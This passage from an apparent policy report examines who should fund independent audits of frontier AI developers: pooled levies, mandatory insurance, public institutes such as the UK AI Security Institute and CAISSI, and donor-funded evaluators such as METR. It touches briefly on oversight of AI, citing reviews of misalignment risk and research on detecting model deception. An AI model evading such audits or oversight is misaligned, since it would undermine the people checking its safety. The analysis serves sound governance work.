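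Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* explains that the Commission should have laid down its method for counting users in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, rather than in the fee decisions. But according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), the judges found no error in the obligation to pay and kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the procedure. Tar and Newman's *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025) adds that the court didn't decide whether it was fair to estimate user numbers using outside data.

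Meta went to court even though it expected to owe only €11 million for 2024, so large companies will evidently litigate over small sums. Anyone drafting an AI levy should put the formula in the law itself and, where possible, base it on figures companies already report.

### Dividing the bill

The choice of formula can change a developer's share enormously. Take a fund that needs $30 million a year from three invented firms:

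- Atlas is a conglomerate with $180 billion in revenue, mostly from other businesses, and $80 billion in capital spending. It does 40% of the three firms' combined training, measured by computing power.
- Birch is a specialist developer with $18 billion in revenue. It rents most of its data centers, so its capital spending is only $5 billion, but it does 50% of the training.
- Cedar is a start-up with $2 billion in revenue. It builds its own data centers, which cost it $15 billion, and does 10% of the training.

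An expert panel also scores the risk from each firm's models. Birch gets half of the total score, and the others get a quarter each.

| Basis for sharing $30 million | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Revenue | $27 million | $2.7 million | $0.3 million |
| Capital spending | $24 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Training compute | $12 million | $15 million | $3 million |
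| Risk score | $7.5 million | $15 million | $7.5 million |

Equal shares are simple, and they make some sense because any audit has fixed costs. But $10 million is 0.5% of Cedar's revenue and less than 0.01% of Atlas's.

Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts and roughly tracks ability to pay, but it has little to do with the work an audit involves. Atlas pays ten times as much as Birch, even though Birch trains more, because the formula counts revenue from all of Atlas's other businesses. A formula based only on AI revenue would be fairer, but Atlas would have a lot of freedom to decide which sales count as AI.

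Basing contributions on capital spending produces the strangest result, with Cedar paying three times as much as Birch mainly because Cedar builds data centers and Birch rents them. Counting rent as well would fix much of this, but the fund would have to avoid charging both the cloud company and its tenant for the same chips.

Training compute fits the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, which already use it to define a frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check how much compute a developer used, so auditors would need to verify the figures. Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues point out that laws often relied on the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, while later training and the compute used to run a model have become more important.

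Charging by risk is the most attractive basis in principle, since riskier developers need more auditing and safer ones would pay less. But if audit findings feed into the risk score, every criticism raises the developer's bill, and it will fight harder over the draft audit report. If the fund's budget is fixed, a higher score for Birch also lowers the bills for Atlas and Cedar, so rivals would have a reason to lobby to raise one another's scores.

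Combining an equal split with one based on training compute is probably the most defensible option. If the firms split 30% of the budget equally and the rest by training compute, Atlas would pay $11.4 million, Birch $13.5 million and Cedar $5.1 million. Fee waivers for small firms could lower Cedar's share further, but Atlas and Birch would have to cover the difference.

### Objections to a pooled fund

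The most serious objection is that the companies could capture the fund. An auditor paid directly by several developers can survive losing one of them, but an auditor that works only for a fund depends on it. If developers gained control of the fund's board, they could weaken every audit. The contribution formula affects this risk. Under the revenue formula, Atlas supplies 90% of the money, so it could pressure the board of a voluntary fund by hinting that it might leave. Compulsory contributions, set for several years at a time, would remove that threat. Developers could still advise on technical matters without voting on auditors or their findings.

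A voluntary fund could also conflict with competition law. Rivals risk breaking that law when they agree on what to pay a supplier or jointly refuse to deal with one, and a fund does something similar when it sets a standard fee and keeps a list of approved auditors. Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent nonprofit with input from civil society would help with antitrust concerns. The standard fee and the approved list would probably carry less legal risk if a law required them. Contributions based on computing power could reveal one developer's plans to another, but letting only the administrator see the figures should prevent this.

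A voluntary fund also invites free riding. A developer that stays out keeps its money but still benefits from better testing methods and from any public trust that the others' audits earn. Participation in voluntary schemes has been uneven. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many developers had signed the EU code of practice, but Meta and Chinese AI companies had not. A country can legally compel domestic companies to pay, and perhaps foreign ones that sell in its market. It would be much harder to bill an overseas developer that only publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

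Setting up a compulsory fund takes time. Gujarat's regulator approved its reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission, according to 3ie. A new American fund could easily come too late for the first Illinois audits in 2028. In the meantime, the Illinois act leaves developers free to agree to hire whichever qualified firm a nonprofit picks for them at random, and to pay a standard fee through the nonprofit. Such an agreement would be open to free riding and perhaps to antitrust challenge, but it would show whether random assignment works with so few auditors.

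Auditors with no client to satisfy may also become slow, or fill their reports with trivial findings. A developer that hires its own auditor can complain and eventually switch firms. The fund's staff have less at stake, and may never hear that an auditor wasted three weeks of engineers' time. The fund could ask developers to rate auditors on punctuality and use of staff time, but a developer might give low marks to punish a harsh report. It would be safer to collect the ratings before the developer sees the draft, and to give repeat checks more weight than the ratings when deciding which firms stay on the list.

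## When insurers pay for the assessment

An insurer has a stronger reason than a fund's staff to want an accurate audit, because it has to pay the claims if the audit misjudges the risk. A mandatory-insurance law would require every frontier developer to carry cover for the harm it causes to others. Before selling a policy, the insurer would examine the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and add the cost to the premium.

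The developer still pays for the audit indirectly, and it can try to pass the cost on to its customers, as it could with an auditor's fee. But the insurer picks the auditor and settles the scope and price. The developer keeps the important choice of where to buy its insurance.

### Why an insurer might be stricter than an auditor

A lenient auditor faces a penalty only if someone discovers its leniency. An insurer can lose money even if nobody ever learns that its assessment was careless, because it has to pay when a problem it overlooked causes an accident for which the developer is liable.

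Let *d* again be the added chance of losing the client and *m* the client's yearly profit, and suppose that ignoring the problem adds *q* to the yearly chance of a claim for the policy's full limit, *L*. Strictness then pays when

*q* × *L* > *d* × *m*.

With the earlier invented values of 0.5 for *d* and $2 million for *m*, the right-hand side is $1 million.

| Yearly chance of a full claim added by the problem | Cover above which strictness pays |
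|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million |
| 1% | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $10 billion |

An insurer has good reason to be strict about fairly likely accidents, but for rare catastrophes the policy has to be enormous, and the insurer needs enough capital to pay the claims.

The incentive also disappears if courts wouldn't hold the developer responsible. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), but there is still much to dispute about who pays.

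### Weil's proposal

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes the fullest case for this arrangement. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects IVOs to compete for developers' business by being lenient, and doubts that the threat of losing a license would stop them. Weil argues that if an agency had the expertise to second-guess IVOs' technical judgments, there would be much less reason to outsource the work.

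Defenders of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies the safety of electrical goods and charges manufacturers for it. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Charging manufacturers still works, Weil argues, because appliances usually endanger the people who buy them, so buyers want strict tests. A frontier model could harm people who never chose to use it, and customers have less reason to demand protection for them.

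Weil's preferred model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Insurers pay for the harm cars do, so they fund the institute to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

The comparison is limited because carmakers don't buy the motor insurance that funds the institute, so they can't punish a bad rating by switching insurers. A frontier developer could, because it would be both the insurer's customer and the company being assessed. In a closer equivalent, the insurers of the many businesses that use AI would jointly pay to test the models, leaving the developer with no contract to withdraw. An auditor would still need the developer to grant access, though, whereas the institute can buy a car and crash it.

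Weil would leave the government to set the minimum dollar amount of cover for different circumstances and to check that insurers were solvent. Weil thinks neither task takes expertise in AI, though setting a sensible minimum surely takes some. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, a release of model weights or unexpected capabilities would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more where a developer's systems were hard to evaluate, so openness would lower the premium. Being insured would not give the developer legal immunity.

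The proposal has two gaps that a law would need to fill. First, requiring insurance doesn't guarantee an audit, because an insurer may find it cheaper to base premiums on a developer's size and the scale of its deployment. Second, an insurer needs an honest report but has no need to publish it. Weil would partly fill the second gap by requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones.

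### What insurers' inspections have achieved

Insurers have long inspected dangerous machinery. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection regimes for boilers and pressure vessels, but gives no figures on the explosions they prevented.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. It also reports that critical incidents have fallen more than tenfold at American nuclear plants, where insurers inspect sites and rate safety. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance,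 but did the research before joining.

Both are comparisons over time, with no group of uninsured factories or reactors to show what would have happened anyway. Machinery improved in the same decades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants as the insurers. The road-safety record has the same problem. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but insurers founded it only in 1959. Inspection plausibly helped in all these cases, but nobody has tested its effect as rigorously as the researchers in Gujarat tested random assignment with repeat checks.

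Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent, because its underwriters also had to judge fast-changing software. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS, summarizes research by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers arguably also financed the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout adds that some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Withholding findings in this way reduces claims but does not reduce harm.

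Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved, because they now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some mandatory controls. But he notes that the business was profitable even when insurers priced risk crudely. Competition can therefore push insurers to inspect less without ruining them, at least while losses stay ordinary.

An earlier paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), tries to explain the mixed record. Insurance by itself makes a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets this effect, which is most likely where companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout puts frontier AI in that category, and recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a single specialized insurer for the few largest developers. In the model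 above, a monopoly would bring *d* close to zero, because a developer that disliked its assessment could not switch to another insurer.

### Whether insurers would sell the cover

A law can more easily make developers buy insurance than make insurers sell it, and many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. A standard exclusion for generative AI in American general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year, and cites reporting that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described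 insurers as still preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI and may not last. AIG obtained the right to exclude AI but has no current plans to exercise that right. Insurers also excluded hacking from ordinary policies before a separate market for cyber insurance developed, though that took about 20 years. Two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect AI coverage to develop the same way and consider the worries exaggerated.

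Frontier developers have a more immediate shortage of insurance cover. CSIS cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). In its filing for a stock market listing, the company also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

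Insurers' main fear is that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, because many companies may rely on the same model. An insurer can cover a thousand warehouses, by contrast, because they rarely burn down together.

If nobody sells the required cover, developers will probably turn to captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered it. A captive would defeat the purpose of the mandate, because the developer would own the insurer that chooses the auditor. Trout would bar pure captives for this reason.

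The lack of past catastrophes is probably less of an obstacle. Insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Trout reports that by the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years. That was the right order of magnitude, whereas the latest government study at the time had estimated once every 20,000 reactor-years. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the government to run the same exercise for severe AI risks.

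However, AI changes much faster than reactors do, and insurers can't always examine the most capable models. In an analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A mandate could help if it gave insurers a right of access.

### Losses above the limit

No private insurer could pay for the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. Mandatory cover would therefore apply only to harms that private capital can pay for. Above that limit, an insurer has no more at stake than an ordinary auditor, so Weil would keep public oversight of extreme risks. Weil also argues that many of the same precautions reduce both insurable and extreme risks, such as protecting model weights and containing models during tests.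 That seems right for the Hugging Face break-in, but less so for a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, because the safeguards that matter there may have little effect on everyday claims.

Several proposals would extend cover to larger losses. In American nuclear power, each operator carries private insurance, all operators share the losses above it, and the federal government backs both layers. CSIS describes a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurance companies and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, that outlines a similar system for AI. Each developer would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, and an industry pool would hold tens of billions. Using the invented numbers above, $500 million of cover makes a strict assessment worthwhile if a problem adds at least 0.2% to the yearly chance of a full claim. A $30 billion pool would still cover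 only about 0.2% of a $16 trillion disaster.

The middle layer could give each developer a financial reason to want its rivals audited properly. Under a scheme that Friedman sets out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, if one developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier firms owing more. Friedman expects that developers might respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

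*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. It resembles the pooled fund described earlier, except that its members lose money when an audit misses something. It may also carry less antitrust risk, because a federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, exempts insurers from much of competition law. Trout argues that a mutual is independent enough because no single member controls its board. But with only five or six members, a few large developers could dominate it, and all the members would share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings private.

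If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to provide the cover through a joint company. The American nuclear power industry uses both kinds of insurer.

Government backing can weaken the incentive it is supposed to support. The AIUC report warns that the federal terrorism insurance program works in practice as a subsidy and may encourage carelessness. Charging developers for the backing would help, but only if the charge depended on their safety. The government charged nuclear plants a fixed rate based only on a reactor's power output, as Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The paper proposes a compulsory government scheme with a fee for each training run. The fee would be based on a regular survey that pays experts, including the developers, for informative and honest estimates of the risk. This might price extreme risks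 better than a flat rate, but it wouldn't pay for audits because it relies on surveys instead of inspections.

### Insurance that already requires testing

A few insurers combine coverage with testing. AIUC sells cover only to companies certified against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators repeat the checks every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance that pays out if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Munich Re itself evaluated one insured product, a mortgage-screening tool.

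The company that judges the risk doesn't always bear it. Armilla AI sells insurance against failures such as false output as a managing general agent, on behalf of other insurers. Two syndicates at Lloyd's of London back its policies. Armilla has a direct financial reason to assess risks carefully only to the extent that its own income depends on the claims.

None of these products appears to cover a frontier developer. OpenAI's reported $300 million policy comes closest to substantial cover, but CSIS's account does not mention any requirement for an outside audit. The policies that involve testing also have limits too low to pay for much scrutiny, at $50 million per customer for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla. If an assessment cut the yearly chance of a full claim by one percentage point, it would save an insurer with a $50 million policy $500,000 a year on average, about the price of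 an AAL-1 audit. By the same calculation, the ten-person audit costed earlier, at $2.3 million, would need a policy of at least $230 million to pay for itself.

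## When taxpayers or donors pay

A government or foundation can pay for an audit that would never save an insurer money. Neither has to ask the developer for a fee, but a public auditor still answers to politicians, and a foundation answers to its donors. Both usually need the developer's permission to get inside access.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs more than 100 technical staff. Its budget of £66 million a year would pay for about a dozen of the fifteen-person audit teams costed earlier. The staff design the tests, but ministers set the institute's remit and can change it. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The institute has no legal power to inspect anyone, so developers also influence what it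 tests by choosing which models to submit and how early.

Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. That would pay for one fifteen-person team and leave $3 million for the rest of CAISSI's work.

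### How a public auditor can lose its independence

In the same November 2026 story, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, say CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

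CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is filling in. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and ABC News reports that in August Congress began asking why.

None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding. Some people cited in the story fear this, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. But CAISSI has much the same incentive as a private auditor that might lose a client. An administration that dislikes a report can cut the budget, replace the director or shelve the report. Since CAISSI has only one funder, it can't spread the risk over several clients as an audit firm can.

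The administration negotiated the White House accord, so evidence that the signatories' safeguards are poor would embarrass it as well as the companies. Government auditors could also face pressure to be harsh, which private auditors rarely do, because a government that has fallen out with a developer might welcome a critical report on it.

Congress could reduce the pressure by funding CAISI several years ahead and requiring it to publish its findings by fixed dates. The duty to publish would probably help more, since officials would have to break the law to withhold a report. Secret details could go in a classified annex.

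### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission is in a stronger position because it doesn't have to wait for developers to offer access. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a provider's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access through an API or even to the source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

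If the Commission appoints outside experts to do this work, the EU budget has to cover their costs, because the AI Act doesn't include a supervisory fee like the one in the Digital Services Act. METR, a private evaluator, already gets a small part of its income from a contract to help the Commission's European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Formally, this arrangement gives the developer less control over the audit than any other in force. The developer doesn't choose the expert, negotiate the price or decide whether to grant access. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any model in a given year, and the Commission, which is also a political body, might hesitate to examine an American company during a trade dispute.

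### Which tests should be public

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should take a direct part in the most sensitive tests and leave much of the rest to private auditors. The paper compares nine mostly American auditing regimes in high-risk industries and splits each audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt.

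In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and overseeing auditors. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees them. Stein and colleagues think AI resembles aviation when a test requires partial or full access to a model's internals. They think private firms under public supervision could audit governance and security, and run tests that only query the model from outside.

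The comparison shows who audits in each industry, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether public auditors are more effective. Aviation is not a very reassuring precedent either, since many of Boeing's in-house certifiers felt pressure from management. The argument about secrecy is more convincing. A government can keep the details of a bioweapons test classified and still act on the result, whereas a nonprofit can do little with evidence it can't publish.

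Staffing is the main obstacle. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU could need hundreds of public employees for auditing. If CAISI had 200, its present budget would leave $50,000 per employee to cover salary, computing and office space. Stein and colleagues recommend combining public budgets with industry fees, so developers would pay part of the cost through a levy.

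### What the nonprofits accept

Nonprofit evaluators differ widely in whose money they take. METR has the strictest published policy. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, many individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, through which British taxpayers pay for a little of METR's work.

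METR's rule used to be looser. In an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

AVERI still takes such gifts. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists several current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies among its donors, and says that no donor provides a majority of the money. He told Kahn that these are people who "would love to see more accountability". That may well be true, but employees of AI companies often own shares in them. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so the conflict is less direct than it would be for METR. It still matters somewhat, because AVERI's staff help write the standards that auditors may use.

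Epoch AI's experience shows why disclosure also matters. In December 2024 Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. It did not confirm that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions until January 2025, after public criticism. By then OpenAI was already advertising its FrontierMath score. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

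Developers' money can also reach evaluators indirectly. Anthropic helps finance the AI Safety Fund, which has given a grant to SecureBio, now one of the evaluators working with Anthropic. The connection is weak because the fund has other backers and the grant was for research, but a rule against direct payments wouldn't cover it.

### Free access as payment

Even evaluators that refuse cash usually accept free use of the models. METR acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered API credits to AVERI.

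METR's funding statement doesn't give a dollar value for the tokens. The best available comparison is Epoch AI's $600,000 computing grant. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. If METR's free tokens are worth about as much as Epoch's grant, they amount to less than 1% of the $71 million, and METR could afford to buy them.

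But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also supplied equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial test comfortably, but the operational test is harder to meet while its team works on Anthropic's equipment and in its offices.

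For ordinary testing, developers could give the same credits to every qualified evaluator through an outside administrator. A company then couldn't cut off one evaluator for a critical report without cutting off the rest. Access to internal systems is too sensitive to give to every qualified evaluator, and would probably have to be guaranteed by law.

### Does refusing payment secure independence?

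Anthropic now pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in the company, while METR evaluates it without a fee. In announcing the Accenture arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

METR's largest assessment of Anthropic so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. METR's donors paid for the labor, which was worth about $250,000 at AVERI's cost per staff-year.

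METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was planning to go public later that month. An auditor that needed its next fee from Anthropic might have softened or delayed its judgment about the threshold.

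This is some evidence that refusing money helps, but it isn't strong, partly because the main finding fitted what the company was already saying publicly. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and an outside report of rapid acceleration makes that call look more reasonable.

The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is believable, but outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary. They also can't repeat much of METR's reasoning. METR says a lot of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers need such evidence most because another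 careful evaluator might have read it differently.

METR did win some protection. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that redactions had taken place, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had been able to veto publication of a lighter review, which came out in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously even if nobody uses it.

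METR's funding had little to do with any of these terms. Anthropic invited METR in, and could have asked for the same right to redact if a government or an insurer had been paying the evaluator. If the invitations stopped, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose the access that makes its best work possible, and perhaps some donors who support it for that reason. In the earlier model of an auditor's incentives, the yearly value of seeing inside the company would replace the yearly profit from a client. METR's founder acknowledged that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example.

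The Illinois act will partly address this from 2028 by giving compliance auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need. But the developer will still choose the auditor and may redact the published report.

### Whether donors can pay every year

Donors could easily afford shallow audits. AAL-1 audits of all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year at the published estimate. Deeper audits would be harder to afford. Labor for fifteen-person teams at ten developers would cost $70 million a year, nearly everything METR raised in its six months of fundraising. METR's donors gave that money to expand its team and its research, not to provide a permanent audit service. AVERI, which is much smaller, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target when it launched in January 2026.

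A foundation can also change its priorities and stop funding an audit that the law requires every year. The risk is greatest for an organization with one dominant donor. Epoch AI, for example, lists $8.5 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. If an auditor lost a donor of that size, the developer would still be legally required to get an audit and would probably end up paying for it directly. Multi-year grants would at least give the auditor time to find other funding.

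Even a reliable donor might have better uses for the money. For instance, few others will pay for research into how to detect deception by a model, and money spent on routine audits can't fund that research.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Such support protects METR from a single donor with a grievance, but works less well if many of the donors have invested in the same company.

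Several of the main donors to AI safety were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR names both organizations among its supporters. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money behind Coefficient Giving, which funds AVERI and Epoch AI but isn't among METR's named donors.

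Owning shares in a developer doesn't mean that a donor wants lenient audits. Tallinn signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic's sales. A donor could also hold the shares through a charity and gain nothing personally. But the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, so an evaluator hoping for a larger grant would have a slight reason to want the company to succeed.

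METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. Evaluators would be sensible to also disclose their largest donors' holdings in the company under review. The Illinois act probably won't require this, because it bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer but doesn't mention the investments of the auditor's funders.

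## Whether developers should bear the cost

Governments and foundations could pay for at least some audits, so making developers pay needs a better justification than a lack of other funders. The usual justifications are fairness, incentives and developers' wealth. Some of these support a different kind of payment from the audit fee in current laws.

### Developers create the risk

In 1972 the OECD adopted the polluter-pays principle, under which polluters bear the cost of the measures that governments require to prevent and control pollution. An independent audit is roughly that kind of measure. The comparison works only if frontier models expose outsiders to a risk they didn't agree to, and if whoever exposes others to a risk has a duty to pay for controlling it. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that frontier models endanger outsiders.

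It is less clear that developers alone create the danger, since criminals and careless customers contribute to many of the harms. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) argued that developers can't reasonably predict or control every use of a general-purpose model, and that companies building products on one should expect some liability for their own uses. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that a harm usually takes two parties, so calling one of them the cause assumes part of the answer. Shared responsibility matters a lot when a customer has modified a chatbot, but much less for a compliance audit, because only the developer decides whether to follow its own safety framework.

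In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou reasoned that a company will do too much of a harmful activity if outsiders bear some of the harm, and that a charge equal to their loss would correct this. Suppose that releasing a model with weak safeguards would earn a developer $10 million but cause outsiders $15 million of expected harm. Without a charge, the developer would release the model. If it had to pay $15 million for that harm, it would fix the safeguards first or hold the model back.

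A developer that owes its auditor $2.3 million whether or not it releases a model has no reason to consider the fee when making that decision. A careful developer may also pay as much as a reckless one. Pigou's reasoning therefore supports liability for harm, or a levy that rises with risk, much better than it supports a flat fee. The fee can still reduce harm indirectly if the auditor finds weak safeguards and someone acts on the report.

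### Developers can control the risk most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For frontier AI, that is often the developer, which can fix a flaw once for thousands of customers.

A developer can also make the audit cheaper. Suppose it could spend $200,000 on organizing its records to cut the auditor's bill by $500,000. A developer that pays the auditor will do this because it saves $300,000 overall, but if taxpayers pay, it would spend $200,000 and get little back beyond fewer interruptions for its staff. Paying the auditor also gives the developer a reason to provide access that makes the audit cheaper.

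The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, though, can't always test for it most cheaply. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in biological and nuclear defense that no private company can replicate. If testing a model for help with bioweapons requires classified information, it makes little sense for ten developers to each hire someone to attempt it. Calabresi's argument then favors having the government run that test, although it could still bill the developer.

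### Developers benefit and can afford it

A good audit report can help a developer win customers, reassure investors and perhaps get cheaper insurance. If those who benefit from a service should pay for it, the developer should pay for its audit.

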